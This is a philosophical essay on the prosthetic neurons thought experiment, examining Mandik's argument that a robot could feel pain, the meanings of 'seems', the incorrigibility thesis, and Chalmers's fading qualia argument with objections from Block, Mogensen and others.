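# The prosthetic neurons thought experiment and whether seeming to be in pain entails being in pain

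## Pain, function and three meanings of "seems"

In the prosthetic neurons thought experiment, surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with microchips, each of which responds to its neighbours and acts on them just as the old cell did. The patient has a bad headache. She complains of it before the first operation and after the last, and she never says, or apparently thinks, that it has let up in between. The question is whether her head still hurts once she has no neurons left.

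In *Robot Pain* (2017), Pete Mandik uses a prosthetic neurons case to argue that a robot could feel pain. David Chalmers, whose versions are better known, uses such cases to defend a more general claim about which physical systems have conscious experiences, meaning states that feel like something to have, such as a headache. Philosophers call the felt qualities of these states qualia. Mandik has to show that the patient is in pain from the fact that she seems to herself to be, so he relies on the principle, which sounds close to obvious, that whoever seems to themselves to be in pain is in pain. Whether the principle is true depends partly on what "pain" means and much more on what "seems" means.

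### Damage, detection and feeling

When someone hits a thumb with a hammer, the blow injures tissue, nerve endings in the thumb send signals to the spinal cord, and the thumb hurts. Physiologists call the signalling nociception. It usually leads to pain, but either can occur without the other. *Nociception versus Pain*, a short explainer from the University of California, San Francisco, gives an example of each. Surgery may raise the heart rate and blood pressure of a patient under general anaesthetic, which is nociception without pain. After a stroke, damage in the brain can leave a patient in pain without any nociception.

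Injury and pain also don't always occur together. *The Landscape of Chronic Pain* (2019), a medical review, describes a builder who had a 15-centimetre nail through his boot and was in such pain that he needed strong painkillers and sedation before doctors could remove it. The nail had passed between his toes without harming them. In the Second World War, Henry Beecher, an American army doctor, questioned 215 seriously wounded soldiers. A third said they felt no pain and another quarter only slight pain, as Bourke (2013) recounts in *What Is Pain?*, a lecture on the history of the subject. The men were not generally insensitive to pain, since the same patients protested as loudly as anyone else at a clumsily placed needle. All this evidence relies on people's own reports of their pain, which Beecher could not inspect as he could their wounds.

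We say that a pain is in the thumb, which suggests that "pain" refers to the injury. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pain*, Murat Aydede tests this idea with the case of John, who has an excruciating experience caused by a physical condition in his thigh. If "pain" meant the condition, John would not be in pain when he had the same experience with nothing wrong in his thigh, as happens with phantom limbs. He would also be in pain when the condition was present but an anaesthetic had removed the experience. Both results sound wrong, so the everyday concept of pain seems to apply to the experience. The International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) also defines pain as an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience.

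Some philosophers do not tie pain to conscious experience. *Bad by Nature* treats pains as bodily episodes that are bad in some way, with no essential link to consciousness. According to Bain, Brady and Corns (2015) in *The Philosophy of Pain*, Valerie Hardcastle holds that the brain's processing of pain is what matters for morality and treatment, whether or not the patient is conscious of anything. Even on these views, one can still ask whether a given pain hurts.

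The patient with the chips can still sprain an ankle, and her chips still pass on the signals that her neurons used to pass on, so if "pain" meant damage or the detection of damage, there would be little to argue about. Mandik identifies his subject through the problem of other minds. He uses some aspects of pain to decide that somebody else is suffering. There are other aspects that he might, in a philosophical mood, doubt anybody else has ever had, and he asks whether a robot could have those.

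### Functional organization

The chips preserve the brain's functional organization, the pattern in which its parts affect one another. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, defines this by the number of components, the number of possible states for each component, and the rules of dependence. The rules specify how each component's state depends on the previous states of all the components and on inputs to the system, and how the system's outputs depend on the earlier states. The definition does not depend on what the components are made of.

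A toy device shows how little this requires. It has a button, and a bell that rings only after somebody has pressed the button at two successive moments. It also contains two components, A and B, each of which can be up or down.

- A is up if someone pressed the button one moment earlier, and otherwise down.
- B is up if, one moment earlier, someone pressed the button while A was already up, and otherwise down.
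- The bell rings if B was up one moment earlier.

Two presses in a row then give this history:

| Moment | Button | A | B | Bell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pressed | down | down | silent |
| 2 | pressed | up | down | silent |
| 3 | not pressed | up | up | silent |
| 4 | not pressed | down | down | rings |

An electrician could build this out of relays, counting a closed relay as "up" and an open one as "down". A plumber could build it out of two water tanks, counting full as "up" and empty as "down", with floats and valves to carry out the rules. The table is true of both machines, so in Chalmers's vocabulary they realize the same functional organization. If relay A were replaced with a tank, connected to the remaining relay by a float switch, the hybrid would have that organization too.

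To share an organization in Chalmers's sense, two systems must also be in corresponding states. Suppose A is up in the relay machine and down in the tank machine. Their rules are identical, but one more press will make the relay machine ring and leave the tank machine silent. Without the added requirement, Chalmers's sleeping twin would count as sharing his organization while plainly not sharing his experiences.

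A system's organization can be described at a finer or coarser grain. Describing the bell machine as a single component that is either ringing or silent leaves out the rule about two presses. A description of a brain as two hemispheres that influence each other would likewise miss nearly everything the brain does. Chalmers chooses a grain fine enough to determine how the system behaves and how it would behave in other circumstances, and he thinks the level of single neurons is probably fine enough. A functional isomorph of a person is a system that has the same organization at that grain and is in the corresponding state.

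Mandik and Chalmers both describe a match at about the level of the single cell. Mandik calls the chip-brained patient a "coarse-grained causal isomorph" because he is comparing that level with chemistry, whereas Chalmers treats it as fine-grained by comparison with hemispheres. Silicon and living cells differ in many causal properties, which is why tests can tell a chip from a neuron, but Mandik requires the chip to match the neuron only in the properties that other neurons respond to.

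### Possible in which sense

A functional isomorph is defined without reference to experience. Chalmers nevertheless holds that any functional isomorph of a conscious system has the same experiences as the original, a claim he calls the principle of organizational invariance. His opponents think absent qualia are possible, meaning that a functional isomorph of a conscious being could have no experience at all. Ned Block's example was the population of China, organized so that its members do the work of a brain's neurons. Block thought it bizarre to suppose that this system would have a mind. Chalmers answers that a hundred billion neurons do produce a mind, which is just as bizarre.

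When people ask whether absent qualia are possible they may have either of two questions in mind. A thing is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction. A dropped stone that hangs in mid-air passes that test. It fails the test of natural possibility, because the laws of nature that actually hold do not allow it. (Many philosophers recognize a further grade, metaphysical possibility, which Chalmers here puts on the logical side of the line.)

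Chalmers is willing to grant that absent qualia make sense, and that this may be enough to refute the strongest forms of functionalism, on which being in pain simply is having a certain functional organization. Granting this does not threaten organizational invariance, because he proposes the principle as a law of nature. A universe without relativity also makes sense, and that is no evidence against Einstein. Most of the arguments about replaced neurons therefore concern natural possibility rather than engineering. Perhaps nobody could ever fit a working chip into the space a neuron leaves, but he sees no reason why such an obstacle should bear on the principle.

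Mandik concludes that robot pain is "possible" but does not say in which sense. Logical possibility would be a modest conclusion, because even someone convinced that pain requires living tissue might admit that robot pain involves no contradiction. The claim that a robot could feel pain under the actual laws of nature is a stronger challenge to a sceptic.

### Outward, judged and felt seeming

Outward seeming means looking to others as if one is in pain. Suppose a footballer who wants a free kick rolls about clutching his shin after a light tackle. He seems to the referee to be in pain, although he knows that he is not.

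A minute later he is on his feet, arguing. The hip he landed on has started to ache, but he is absorbed in the argument and has formed no belief about it. This is felt seeming, an experience that feels like pain, without any judgement that he is in pain. Then he looks down, mistakes somebody else's blood on his sock for his own, and for a second believes that his leg hurts, although he feels only the cold of the physiotherapist's spray in that leg. This is judged seeming, the belief that one is in pain, without felt pain.

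The second and third episodes are open to dispute, since one may doubt that there are unnoticed aches or that a man could sincerely mistake cold for pain, even for a second. But anyone who denies that these things happen is making a claim about minds, and needs an argument that doesn't rest only on the meaning of "seems".

In *Pain and Incorrigibility*, Peter Langland-Hassan uses the Müller-Lyer illusion to distinguish the felt kind of seeming from the judged kind. Two parallel lines of equal length look unequal, even to someone who has just measured them. To that person, the lines appear unequal in what Langland-Hassan calls the sensorial sense and equal in the doxastic sense, which concerns belief. Both appearances can occur at once because sensations and beliefs are different states. Schwitzgebel (2007) claims in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* that people make gross errors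 about their own current experience, even when they reflect on it at length in good conditions. If he is right, the two states often differ.

In his premise-by-premise version of the argument, Mandik writes about how things seem "from the first-person point of view". This rules out merely seeming to others to be in pain, as the footballer does when he performs for the referee. Mandik could still mean either judged or felt seeming, since a person's beliefs about his pain and his experience of it are both part of his own point of view.

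### Incorrigibility and self-intimation

Mandik names two theses that connect seeming to be in pain with being in pain. The incorrigibility thesis is that anyone who seems to themselves, from the first-person point of view, to be in pain is in pain. The self-intimation thesis is the converse, that anyone who is in pain seems to themselves to be in pain. The replacement argument depends on the incorrigibility thesis, while an opposing argument that Mandik adapts from John Searle depends on the self-intimation thesis.

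It is easy to slide from one to the other, and a table of the four combinations shows why one should not.

| | In pain | Not in pain |
|---|---|---|
| **Seems to oneself to be in pain** | Ordinary pain. Compatible with both theses. | Illusory pain. Incompatible with incorrigibility, compatible with self-intimation. |
| **Does not seem to oneself to be in pain** | Unnoticed pain. Incompatible with self-intimation, compatible with incorrigibility. | Ordinary absence of pain. Compatible with both theses. |

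If people sometimes had unnoticed pains but never illusory ones, incorrigibility would be true and self-intimation false. If they sometimes had illusory pains but never unnoticed ones, the reverse would be true. Similarly, a smoke alarm that never gives a false alarm may still miss some fires, and one that detects every fire may still give false alarms.

Other writers use "incorrigibility" and "self-intimation" a little differently. Langland-Hassan applies incorrigibility only to beliefs, and it rules out both believing that one is in pain when one is not and believing that one is not in pain when one is. This covers more than Mandik's thesis, but it doesn't imply self-intimation, because a person may be in pain and have no belief about whether they are. For Aydede, self-intimation means that whoever feels pain knows it. Some philosophers call a belief incorrigible if nobody else is in a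 position to correct it, even though it could be false.

The meaning of the incorrigibility thesis depends on the kind of seeming involved. If it is outward seeming, the thesis is false, and the footballer is a counterexample. If it is felt seeming, the thesis is nearly a truism, given that the pain in question is felt pain, because anyone who has an experience that feels like pain is in pain. If it is judged seeming, the thesis makes a substantial claim about human beings, namely that no one ever mistakenly believes they are in pain.

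Mandik cannot simply choose the safest reading of "seems", because he also has to show that the patient still seems to herself to be in pain as the chips replace her neurons. If judging is a matter of what a brain does, her judgements survive the replacement, since the chips do everything the neurons did. But whether her experiences survive is the point in dispute, so assuming from the start that it still feels to her as if her head hurts would assume most of the conclusion.

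The thesis also allows no exceptions, so one sincere mistake by anyone would refute it. Such a mistake would be compatible with the weaker claim that people of sound mind are usually right about what they feel, and that claim is reason enough for a doctor to follow the IASP's advice and respect a patient's report of pain.

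## Replacing a person's neurons one by one: the argument for robot pain

### From meaning to pain

Mandik traces the thought experiment at least as far back as Gilbert Harman's book *Thought* (1973), published more than forty years before Mandik used it to argue about pain. Several other writers used it in between, though not all to argue for the same conclusion.

In 1980 the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn used the case against John Searle, who held that running a program is never enough for understanding, or for meaning anything by one's words, because these depend on the causal powers of brains. Pylyshyn asked his readers to suppose that chips replaced more and more of their brain cells, each chip with the same inputs and outputs as the cell it replaced. They would go on talking just as before. If Searle was right, Pylyshyn thought, they would eventually stop meaning anything by what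 they said, and he found that astonishing. *Does neural computation feel like something?* (2025), a neuroscience paper, credits him with arguing that consciousness would survive the replacement, but his argument was about meaning, and other people applied the case to consciousness later.

In Arnold Zuboff's *The Story of a Brain* (1981), a rich young man's body is rotting away, so his scientist friends keep his brain in a nutrient bath and induce in it the firing patterns of pleasant experiences. One night a drunken watchman splits the brain in two. The friends believe that only the pattern of firing matters, so they keep the halves in separate laboratories and use a pre-set program to feed each half the impulses that the other would have sent. Ten centuries later every neuron has its own bath and its own attendant, and the attendants replace worn neurons with fresh ones of the same kind,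 not with silicon chips. Then one attendant realizes that if only the pattern matters, the neurons firing in any attendant's head already supply everything that the baths supply. Zuboff uses the story to attack the theory that the right neural activity is all an experience requires, not to show that experience survives replacement.

Mandik's surgeons preserve the power of each part of the brain to affect the others, which the young man's friends gave up. The neuroscience paper isolates this power in a simulation of five neurons. The neurons' responses to a green light were recorded, and a simulated electrode then held each neuron to its recorded activity. When the green light was shown again, the neurons already matched the recording, so the electrode injected no current and they did exactly what they would have done without it. But with the electrode in place, they could no longer have responded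 differently to a red light, so the paper concludes that the computation had changed. It presents this as a problem for anyone who thinks that experience arises from computation. Mandik's case avoids this problem because each chip does what the old neuron did and would also have done what the neuron would have done in other circumstances.

Cuda (1985) shifted the question to consciousness. Searle had described creatures that match human beings functionally, down to the firing of neurons, but are made of things like water pipes, and he relied on his readers' sense that such creatures could not be conscious. He concluded that conscious states require the right material, and Cuda argued against this conclusion. In 1995 and 1996, Chalmers, who lists Pylyshyn and Cuda among his forerunners, argued for a general law, organizational invariance, by arguing that denying it has implausible consequences.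 This law alone does not establish that a robot could be in pain. Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that it could be true even if the laws of nature allowed only neurons and similar cells to realize the organization that consciousness requires. Mandik wants his argument to end with a robot, so he has to suppose that surgeons could have suitable prosthetic neurons.

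### NaturalPete and RobotPete

To make a robot that feels pain, Mandik proposes starting with something that already feels pain and copying as much of it as possible. He assumes for simplicity that everything relevant is in the nervous system. In each operation, a surgeon replaces one nerve cell with a matching chip. The patient, NaturalPete, becomes RobotPete once every natural nerve cell has been replaced. Each operation preserves his causal structure, so RobotPete is NaturalPete's "coarse-grained causal isomorph".

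The chips need not match neurons in every respect. A silicon chip might weigh more than the neuron it replaces, or look different on an X-ray, but neighbouring neurons can't respond to these differences because they respond only to the signals they receive. Mandik supposes that a chip can exchange the same signals with a neuron as the original cell did, and that two chips can then do the same with each other.

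Chalmers describes how the signals between neurons might change during the replacement. A lone chip needs converters that turn incoming chemical and electrical signals into digital ones and turn its output back. Once two neighbouring cells have both been replaced by chips, the surgeons can swap the converters between them for a digital connection. By the end, the parts and the signals inside the patient's head are both of a different kind, and only the pattern of dependence among the parts is the same.

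Someone who thinks pain depends on the chemistry inside the cell will object that the surgeons are removing what makes the patient feel pain. The description of the chip doesn't rule this out. If a chip did leave out something pain depends on, the neighbouring cells would behave exactly as before, and the patient would make the same complaints. Mandik needs his premises to show that this hasn't happened.

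### The four premises

In other words than Mandik's, the argument runs:

1. If an isomorph of a being that feels pain also feels pain, and does so because it is an isomorph, then robot pain is possible.
2. Surgeons can turn you into your own isomorph, one neuron at a time, and at every stage you will still seem to yourself, from the first-person point of view, to be in pain.
3. Anyone who seems to themselves, from that point of view, to be in pain is in pain.
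4. So anything that is your isomorph feels pain because it is your isomorph.

And so robot pain is possible.

Mandik allows that Pete's pain may well stop during an operation, but because of the anaesthetic rather than the chip. He claims only that whenever Pete is awake, it still seems to him that he is in pain.

The last step, from isomorphs to robots, is fairly safe. RobotPete is not a typical robot, since he still has Pete's skin and liver, but Mandik uses the word loosely to cover technological artefacts and even computer simulations. Someone who thinks that pain requires a living body should dispute Mandik's assumption that only the nervous system matters.

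The fourth premise doesn't follow from the second and third, although Mandik says it follows straightforwardly. If surgeons can do what he describes, and if seeming to be in pain guarantees being in pain, then Pete can still be in pain after his last operation. It doesn't follow that every isomorph of Pete would be in pain, or that Pete is in pain because of his organization. A dualist might hold that Pete has a soul, which stayed with his body throughout the operations and feels the pain. She could then agree that RobotPete has a headache but deny that a soulless duplicate with the same chips would feel anything.

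Mandik does not need the general claim. If Pete could still be in pain after the last operation, and he is by then a robot, then a robot could be in pain. This shorter argument uses only the operation and the incorrigibility thesis. It does not explain why RobotPete is in pain, but Mandik's conclusion doesn't require an explanation.

In both versions, "possible" has the same sense as "can" in the description of the surgery. To reach the stronger conclusion, that robots could feel pain under the actual laws of nature, Mandik has to assume that those laws permit the chips.

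The incorrigibility thesis also has to hold for people with chips. Even if everyone who has ever sincerely believed they were in pain was right, all of them had neurons, and a sceptic about robots could say that they were right because they had neurons. Mandik therefore needs a connection between seeming to be in pain and being in pain that doesn't depend on what the brain is made of. The weaker claim, that people of sound mind are usually right about what they feel, has the same problem if the only evidence for it comes from people with ordinary brains.

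### Why the surgeons go slowly

Mandik has the surgeons replace Pete's neurons gradually, rather than all at once, for a reason to do with evidence. Someone who meets a finished robot can watch it wince and inspect its circuits, and may find that they have the same causal structure as a human brain. This evidence is all external, and a sceptic can accept it and still deny that the robot feels pain. If the change is gradual, readers can imagine being Pete through one operation after another, and ask themselves whether the pain would seem to fade or suddenly disappear.

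People disagree when they judge from outside. In a survey that the philosopher Bryce Huebner published in 2010, 95 people each considered one of four characters, either a human or a robot, with either a human brain or a computer processor. They rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that the character had a belief, such as that 2+2=4, and that the character felt pain.

People were more willing to ascribe pain to the human with a human brain than to any of the other characters. Of the 25 people who considered the human with a processor, the character most like RobotPete, 11 agreed that he felt pain, 8 disagreed and 6 did neither. Responses to the robot with a human brain were similar, with 9 agreeing, 7 disagreeing and 7 doing neither. Beliefs were less contentious, and Huebner found no significant difference in how willing people were to ascribe them to the four characters.

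He ran a second survey, with about 110 people, on emotions instead of pain. People again rated the ordinary human differently from both characters with processors, but this time their ratings for the robot with a human brain did not differ significantly from those for the ordinary human.

The surveys had only about two dozen people for each character, so they could easily have missed real differences, and Huebner warns against treating the lack of a significant difference as the lack of an important one. Even so, the results make it harder to claim that common sense supports either answer to whether a man with a processor for a brain feels pain. They also suggest that silicon is only part of why people hesitate to attribute pain, since many hesitated over a robot with a human brain. Huebner says that his results don't show whether thinking has to be biological, and the same caution applies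 to pain. His respondents were also judging somebody else's pain, whereas Mandik's premise is about how things seem to the patient.

Imagining oneself as Pete may not be much of an improvement. Someone who has never had a chip in her brain is likely to imagine what she already believes would happen. Searle has imagined much the same surgery and described a patient whose experience shrinks to nothing. Any good reason to think that the pain would continue to seem present has to come from what we know about the chips.

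### What keeps the pain seeming present

Zuboff offers such a reason in *What Is a Mind?* (1994). He imagines replacing a chunk of your brain with a gadget of wires and transistors that has the same causal relationship with the rest of the brain as the chunk had. He argues that from this alone we can know that you will behave, speak and think exactly as you would have with the chunk in place, because the gadget affects the parts of the brain responsible for behaviour, speech and thought just as the chunk would have.

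This is convincing as long as the gadget stays outside those parts, but Pete's surgeons replace them too. He will still make the same complaints about his headache, because speech consists of movements and the chips send the right signals to his muscles. But once chips have replaced the cells he thinks with, we cannot be sure that he still thinks his head hurts unless thinking is itself a matter of how the parts of a brain affect one another.

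Mandik gives some reason to believe that RobotPete can judge that he is in pain. He describes memory as a change in an animal that lets it respond differently to the same stimulus at different times, as when it comes to salivate at the sound of a bell. Telling a paint chip from its background likewise depends on the two colours affecting the viewer differently. If judging that one is in pain is an ability of this sort, RobotPete has it. Searle would not accept this. On the view that Pylyshyn attributed to him, RobotPete means nothing by "my head hurts", and presumably he doesn't judge that his head hurts either.

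If "seems" refers to judgement, the premise that pain never stops seeming present assumes that judging is a matter of organization. This assumption is weaker than the conclusion, because many people who accept it doubt that feeling is also a matter of organization. If "seems" refers to felt experience, the stipulation does not support the premise in the same way, because it covers only what each chip does to its neighbours.

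Schneider and Mandik, in *How Philosophy of Mind Can Shape the Future*, raise a different doubt, about whether the surgeons could produce an isomorph at all. They suggest that if a chip failed to support experience as the old tissue did, the patient ought to notice, or at least behave oddly. The chip would then not have reproduced the tissue's effects, and the patient would no longer be an isomorph of her former self. If silicon can't support experience, perhaps every attempt at the operation would fail in this way.

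Schneider and Mandik leave the question open, and their suggestion is less troubling than it sounds. Other cells can respond only to the signals that a chip sends. If it sends the right ones, those cells will respond as usual, whatever the chip may lack. The operation would fail as Schneider and Mandik suggest only if experience affected a neuron's signals in a way that no chip could copy.

### The same patient, and a robot from a factory

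Replacing Pete's neurons also raises the question of whether he would survive. Schneider and Mandik discuss survival mainly in connection with uploading, in which a computer runs an exact model of somebody's brain. In their example, from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, the hero tries to escape a brain tumour by uploading himself, but wakes up on the operating table in the same body as before. One or more uploads may think they are him, but he has not been transferred.

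Pete's position is better, since there is only ever one patient and he never leaves the hospital. But none of his original neurons remain at the end, and philosophers disagree about whether that matters. Mandik is attracted to the idea that a mind is abstract, like the story in a novel, which remains one story however many copies are printed. Schneider objects that minds exist in time and cause things, unlike anything abstract. Mandik and Schneider also mention Derek Parfit, who may have been right that there is no identity to preserve.

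Robot pain is possible on any of these answers. Suppose Pete ceases to exist halfway through and somebody else wakes up with the headache. If it seems to that person that he is in pain, and the incorrigibility thesis is true, then he is in pain. In Zuboff's story, people similarly dismiss the worry that replacing all the neurons would produce a new experiencer, replying that someone would still be having the same experience.

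Whether Pete survives the replacement matters more to the evidence Mandik hoped to get by replacing the neurons gradually. Pete is a useful witness because he had the headache before the first operation and can compare it with what he feels later. If somebody else has taken his place, that person can sincerely report that the pain feels the same as before, but he never had the earlier headache and only seems to remember it because he inherited the brain.

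Suppose that a factory builds an exact duplicate of RobotPete, chip for chip and in the same state. This robot was never human, so there is no conversion that we can imagine living through. Inferring the duplicate's pain from Pete's requires the further principle that whether something hurts now depends on its present organization and not on how it came to be that way. This is plausible for a headache, because it would be strange if a robot's origin could determine whether its head aches now. Schneider and Mandik say that the only real difference between someone whose brain has gradually become silicon and a standard artificial intelligence is their origin.

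History may matter more to what the duplicate thinks. *Functionalism and the Number of Minds* notes that a functionalist need not say that two isomorphic systems have the same thoughts. Two people may be alike in organization, while one thinks about water and the other about a different liquid, because different liquids caused their experiences. The duplicate seems to remember having a headache yesterday, before it existed. If one can think about pain only after having been in pain, then on its first morning the duplicate could not yet judge that it was in pain, even if it was. Someone who relies on judged seeming could not then infer the duplicate's pain from its judgements.

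A duplicate of RobotPete is a very unusual robot. Mandik begins his chapter with more practical ones, such as robots that could replace animals in painful experiments and servants that monitor themselves to avoid damage. A robot servant might limp to protect a damaged ankle joint but have almost nothing else in common with Pete, so the argument from Pete's operations gives no reason to think the ankle does or doesn't hurt.

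## The half-replaced man with a faded headache: Chalmers's fading qualia argument

Mandik infers from RobotPete's complaints that RobotPete is in pain, using a principle that allows no exceptions. Chalmers tries to reach a similar conclusion with a principle that allows many. He considers what happens to the headache while surgeons are still replacing the patient's neurons, and does not require anyone to trust what a fully silicon patient thinks about its own headache.

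### Two ways to lose a headache

The argument is a reductio. Chalmers supposes that silicon cannot support experience, however well it is organized, and derives something hard to believe. If the supposition is right, there could be a functional isomorph of Chalmers, built from chips, that feels nothing. He calls it Robot. Chalmers himself is at a basketball game, with bright uniforms in front of him, fans shouting and a throbbing headache. Between him and Robot is a series of systems with the same organization but more and more chips. Experience must disappear somewhere along the series, either suddenly at a single replacement or by fading.

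Chalmers finds the sudden stop very hard to believe. If replacing one neuron could end the headache, a surgeon could make the headache come and go by switching between that neuron and its chip. Any particular stopping point would also be arbitrary. If the surgeon replaced the decisive neuron in stages, swapping a few molecules would end the headache. Chalmers argues that in the fundamental laws we know, a tiny change in one magnitude does not make another jump. Ned Block, who rejects the argument as a whole, agrees with him here. In *The Border between Seeing and Thinking* (2023), Block adds that brains work through the joint activity of many cells, and that he knows of no accepted model of any brain process in which losing one neuron has massive effects.

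The remaining possibility is that experience fades. Some system in the series must then still feel something, though much less than Chalmers does. Chalmers calls this system Joe. Where Chalmers sees bright red, Joe perhaps sees a tepid pink. Joe hears the crowd as a distant rumble and has the mildest twinge instead of a throbbing headache. But Joe is an isomorph of Chalmers, so he complains of a throbbing headache. If judging is a matter of organization, he also judges that he has one.

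Schwitzgebel (2024), in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, remarks that an experience of pink is different from one of red, but not obviously less of an experience. The headache is a better example because pains clearly vary in intensity.

### A hundred operations

Suppose Joe has a steady headache that he rates at 8 out of 10. Surgeons replace his neurons with prosthetic ones over 100 operations, one per cent (about a billion cells) at a time. Whenever he is awake, somebody asks him how bad the headache is. The table gives his answers and what he would actually feel under two hypotheses. The first is that the pain shrinks in proportion to the neurons he has left, and the second is that it stays at 8 until the replacement of a single neuron in the 61st operation ends all his experience at once.

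| Operations completed | Pain he reports | Pain he feels, if it fades | Pain he feels, if it stops in the 61st operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 50 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| 99 | 8 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 100 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

If the pain stops suddenly, Joe is never wrong about it while he is conscious. His later complaints are false, but by then he is no longer conscious. Chalmers therefore can't object that the sudden stop makes a conscious person mistaken, and has to rely on his objection to arbitrary jumps.

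If the pain fades, a conscious man is wrong about how much pain he feels by 4 points after 50 operations and by nearly 8 after 99. These figures assume a straight-line decline, which I chose for simplicity. The pain might instead stay strong for 80 operations and then dwindle. Any gradual decline will include a stage at which the patient feels little pain but reports a lot.

The last step, from 0.08 to 0, is tiny, and Chalmers can let it pass. This is why he denies that he is offering a version of the old puzzle about the heap of sand, in which someone argues that taking away one grain never turns a heap into something else, and ends up calling a single grain a heap. The corresponding argument about Joe would be that one operation can never make the difference between pain and no pain. Chalmers grants that pain might dwindle to nothing. He objects to the sort of patient it would have to dwindle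 in. (Whether there might be no fact about whether such a patient is conscious is a separate matter, which the reply from vagueness takes up.)

### What Chalmers assumes about Joe

Chalmers rules Joe out by assuming that conscious beings are "generally capable of forming accurate judgments about their experience". He applies this only to beings that are rational and undistracted, with unimpaired faculties and the concepts that the judgement requires. He thinks Joe meets all these conditions. Joe reasons as well as he did before the surgery, unlike patients who deny their own blindness, whose reasoning Chalmers takes to be impaired.

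Joe also differs from a man falling asleep. The sleeper's experience fades too, but so does his functioning, and he doesn't go on believing that he is wide awake and having intense experiences. Similarly, a dog's experience of colour is presumably poorer than ours, but dogs are also worse at telling colours apart. Joe's experience fades while his functioning stays the same, so he can still tell the shades apart and still winces when someone shouts.

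This assumption is much weaker than the incorrigibility thesis, which a single sincere mistake would refute. Chalmers could accept any number of small mistakes, and large ones from people who were drunk or deluded, because he is describing what generally happens. He also presents the assumption as an empirical regularity and admits that the idea of a man like Joe may not be contradictory.

Chalmers's case against fading qualia has to be empirical. According to Block, Adam Pautz argued in an online discussion that Chalmers believes fading qualia occur in some possible worlds, so if they can't occur in ours, that is a contingent fact about our world. It would be strange to discover such a fact just by thinking.

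Chalmers does assume more than Mandik in one respect, because his assumption covers the strength of a pain as well as its presence. The incorrigibility thesis concerns only whether someone is in pain. Halfway through, after 50 operations, Joe rightly judges that he is in pain but is wrong about how much it hurts, so he is already a problem for Chalmers's assumption. He still has a trace of a headache after 99 operations, and he becomes a counterexample to the incorrigibility thesis only when the surgeons finish and he believes he is in pain but feels nothing.

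Chalmers's argument no longer applies after the 100th operation. He allows that a system with no experience at all might well be this badly mistaken, since in a sense there is nobody there to be wrong. As Mogensen points out, anyone who denies that Robot is conscious has already accepted that its complaints are empty, so calling that implausible would not persuade them. Chalmers needs a patient whom his opponent must describe as both conscious and badly mistaken, and he can find one only in the intermediate stages. His argument therefore depends on gradual replacement, whereas Mandik could apply the incorrigibility thesis directly to RobotPete and uses gradual surgery to help readers imagine the case.

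If no patient like Joe could exist, the headache doesn't fade. If it doesn't stop suddenly either, it is still at 8 out of 10 after the last operation, so the supposition that Robot feels nothing was false.

The argument requires Joe to misjudge his experience, not just misreport it. Searle, as a later section describes, imagines a patient who knows that his experience is shrinking but cannot say so. The argument also doesn't depend on the replacement parts being silicon. If tiny people passing messages replaced the neurons instead, the series would end with something like Block's population of China. Those people could then take on one another's jobs, keeping written records of each neuron's state, until a single clerk did the work of the whole brain. Chalmers accepts that the resulting system would have the same experiences as the original brain, though the clerk would not. A reader who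 cannot believe that a system of paperwork has a headache may take this as evidence that an earlier step in the argument is wrong.

### Abrupt loss without an abrupt cause

Several philosophers have questioned whether a sudden stop in experience is really so implausible. Aides, in *Yet Another Objection to Fading and Dancing Qualia*, imagines a vase hanging from a rope that someone cuts one fibre at a time. At some point the rope gives way and the vase is gone. Chalmers anticipates examples of this kind. He says that large effects of small changes generally build up from many gradual dependencies, and that there are always intermediate cases. The falling vase, for example, passes through every height between the hook and the floor.

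Aides's better point is that it isn't clear why consciousness should behave like a physical magnitude. Chalmers holds that physics alone would give us no compelling reason to believe in conscious experience. If the laws that connect brains with experience are additional to the laws of physics, the smoothness of physical laws is only weak evidence that these additional laws are smooth too. Chalmers could fairly reply that this is still some evidence, and that he has claimed only that a sudden stop is implausible.

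Mogensen questions the argument based on the surgeon's switch. Some researchers suspect that ordinary experience comes in brief frames with gaps between them. We wouldn't notice the gaps, because we wouldn't be experiencing anything during them. If so, a headache that blinks on and off is less bizarre than it sounds.

The most exact proposal comes from Sebastián and Martínez (2024), in *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia*. They argue that what often matters about a changing system is where it settles, and this can alter abruptly when conditions alter only slightly. In their example, which Mogensen describes, H measures how vivid a person's experience is, and L corresponds to the number of active neurons in the brain. The vividness changes over time according to the equation

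dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵

Experience holds steady when the right-hand side is zero. This is always true at H = 0. Any other steady value has to satisfy L + H² − H⁴ = 0, and an experience that starts out vivid settles at the largest H that does so. (L must run below zero for the example to work, so it can't be a simple count of neurons.)

When L is 2, H settles at about 1.41, which we take to represent Joe's headache of 8. As the surgeons replace neurons, L falls and the headache weakens. At L = 0, H settles at 1 and the headache is about 5.7. At L = −0.25, H is about 0.71 and the headache is 4. For any lower L, the equation for the nonzero steady values has no solution, so H can settle only at zero. If the surgeons then replace one more neuron, the rest of the headache eventually disappears too.

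Mogensen objects that Sebastián and Martínez give no positive reason to think vividness obeys an equation like this. They say only that we shouldn't assume it doesn't. He also points out that H passes through every value between 0.71 and zero as it falls, and that the equation doesn't determine how long this takes. The abrupt change is in whether a given level of vividness is stable. Adding that only stable levels count as conscious would not help, because H measures vividness, and someone with any vividness at all is having an experience.

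So there is still a Joe in this model, who has a headache of 1 or 2 but complains of an 8. Sebastián and Martínez might reply that he is in this state only briefly, and that a momentary error is easier to accept than one that could last for years. But with the numbers above, the patient whose headache has weakened to 4 would stay that way for as long as the surgeons left him alone. Starting L closer to −0.25 can reduce the earlier fading, but that means choosing the numbers to get the result.

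### Is anything wrong with Joe?

Block thinks that experience depends on the biology of the brain and that a man like Joe is possible. He agrees that it is counterintuitive for someone to be wildly wrong about his own experience, but says that pointing this out is not an argument. He mainly disputes the claim that Joe is unimpaired.

Someone who attends to a slight twinge will normally judge that he has a slight twinge, but Joe's twinge leads him to judge that his head is throbbing. That looks like a serious defect in his introspection. Chalmers calls Joe healthy because the parts of his brain affect one another just as they do in an ordinary person, but this standard of health ignores what Joe feels. Block sees no neutral reason to adopt it, and he thinks that anyone who insists on it is relying on functionalism to argue for functionalism.

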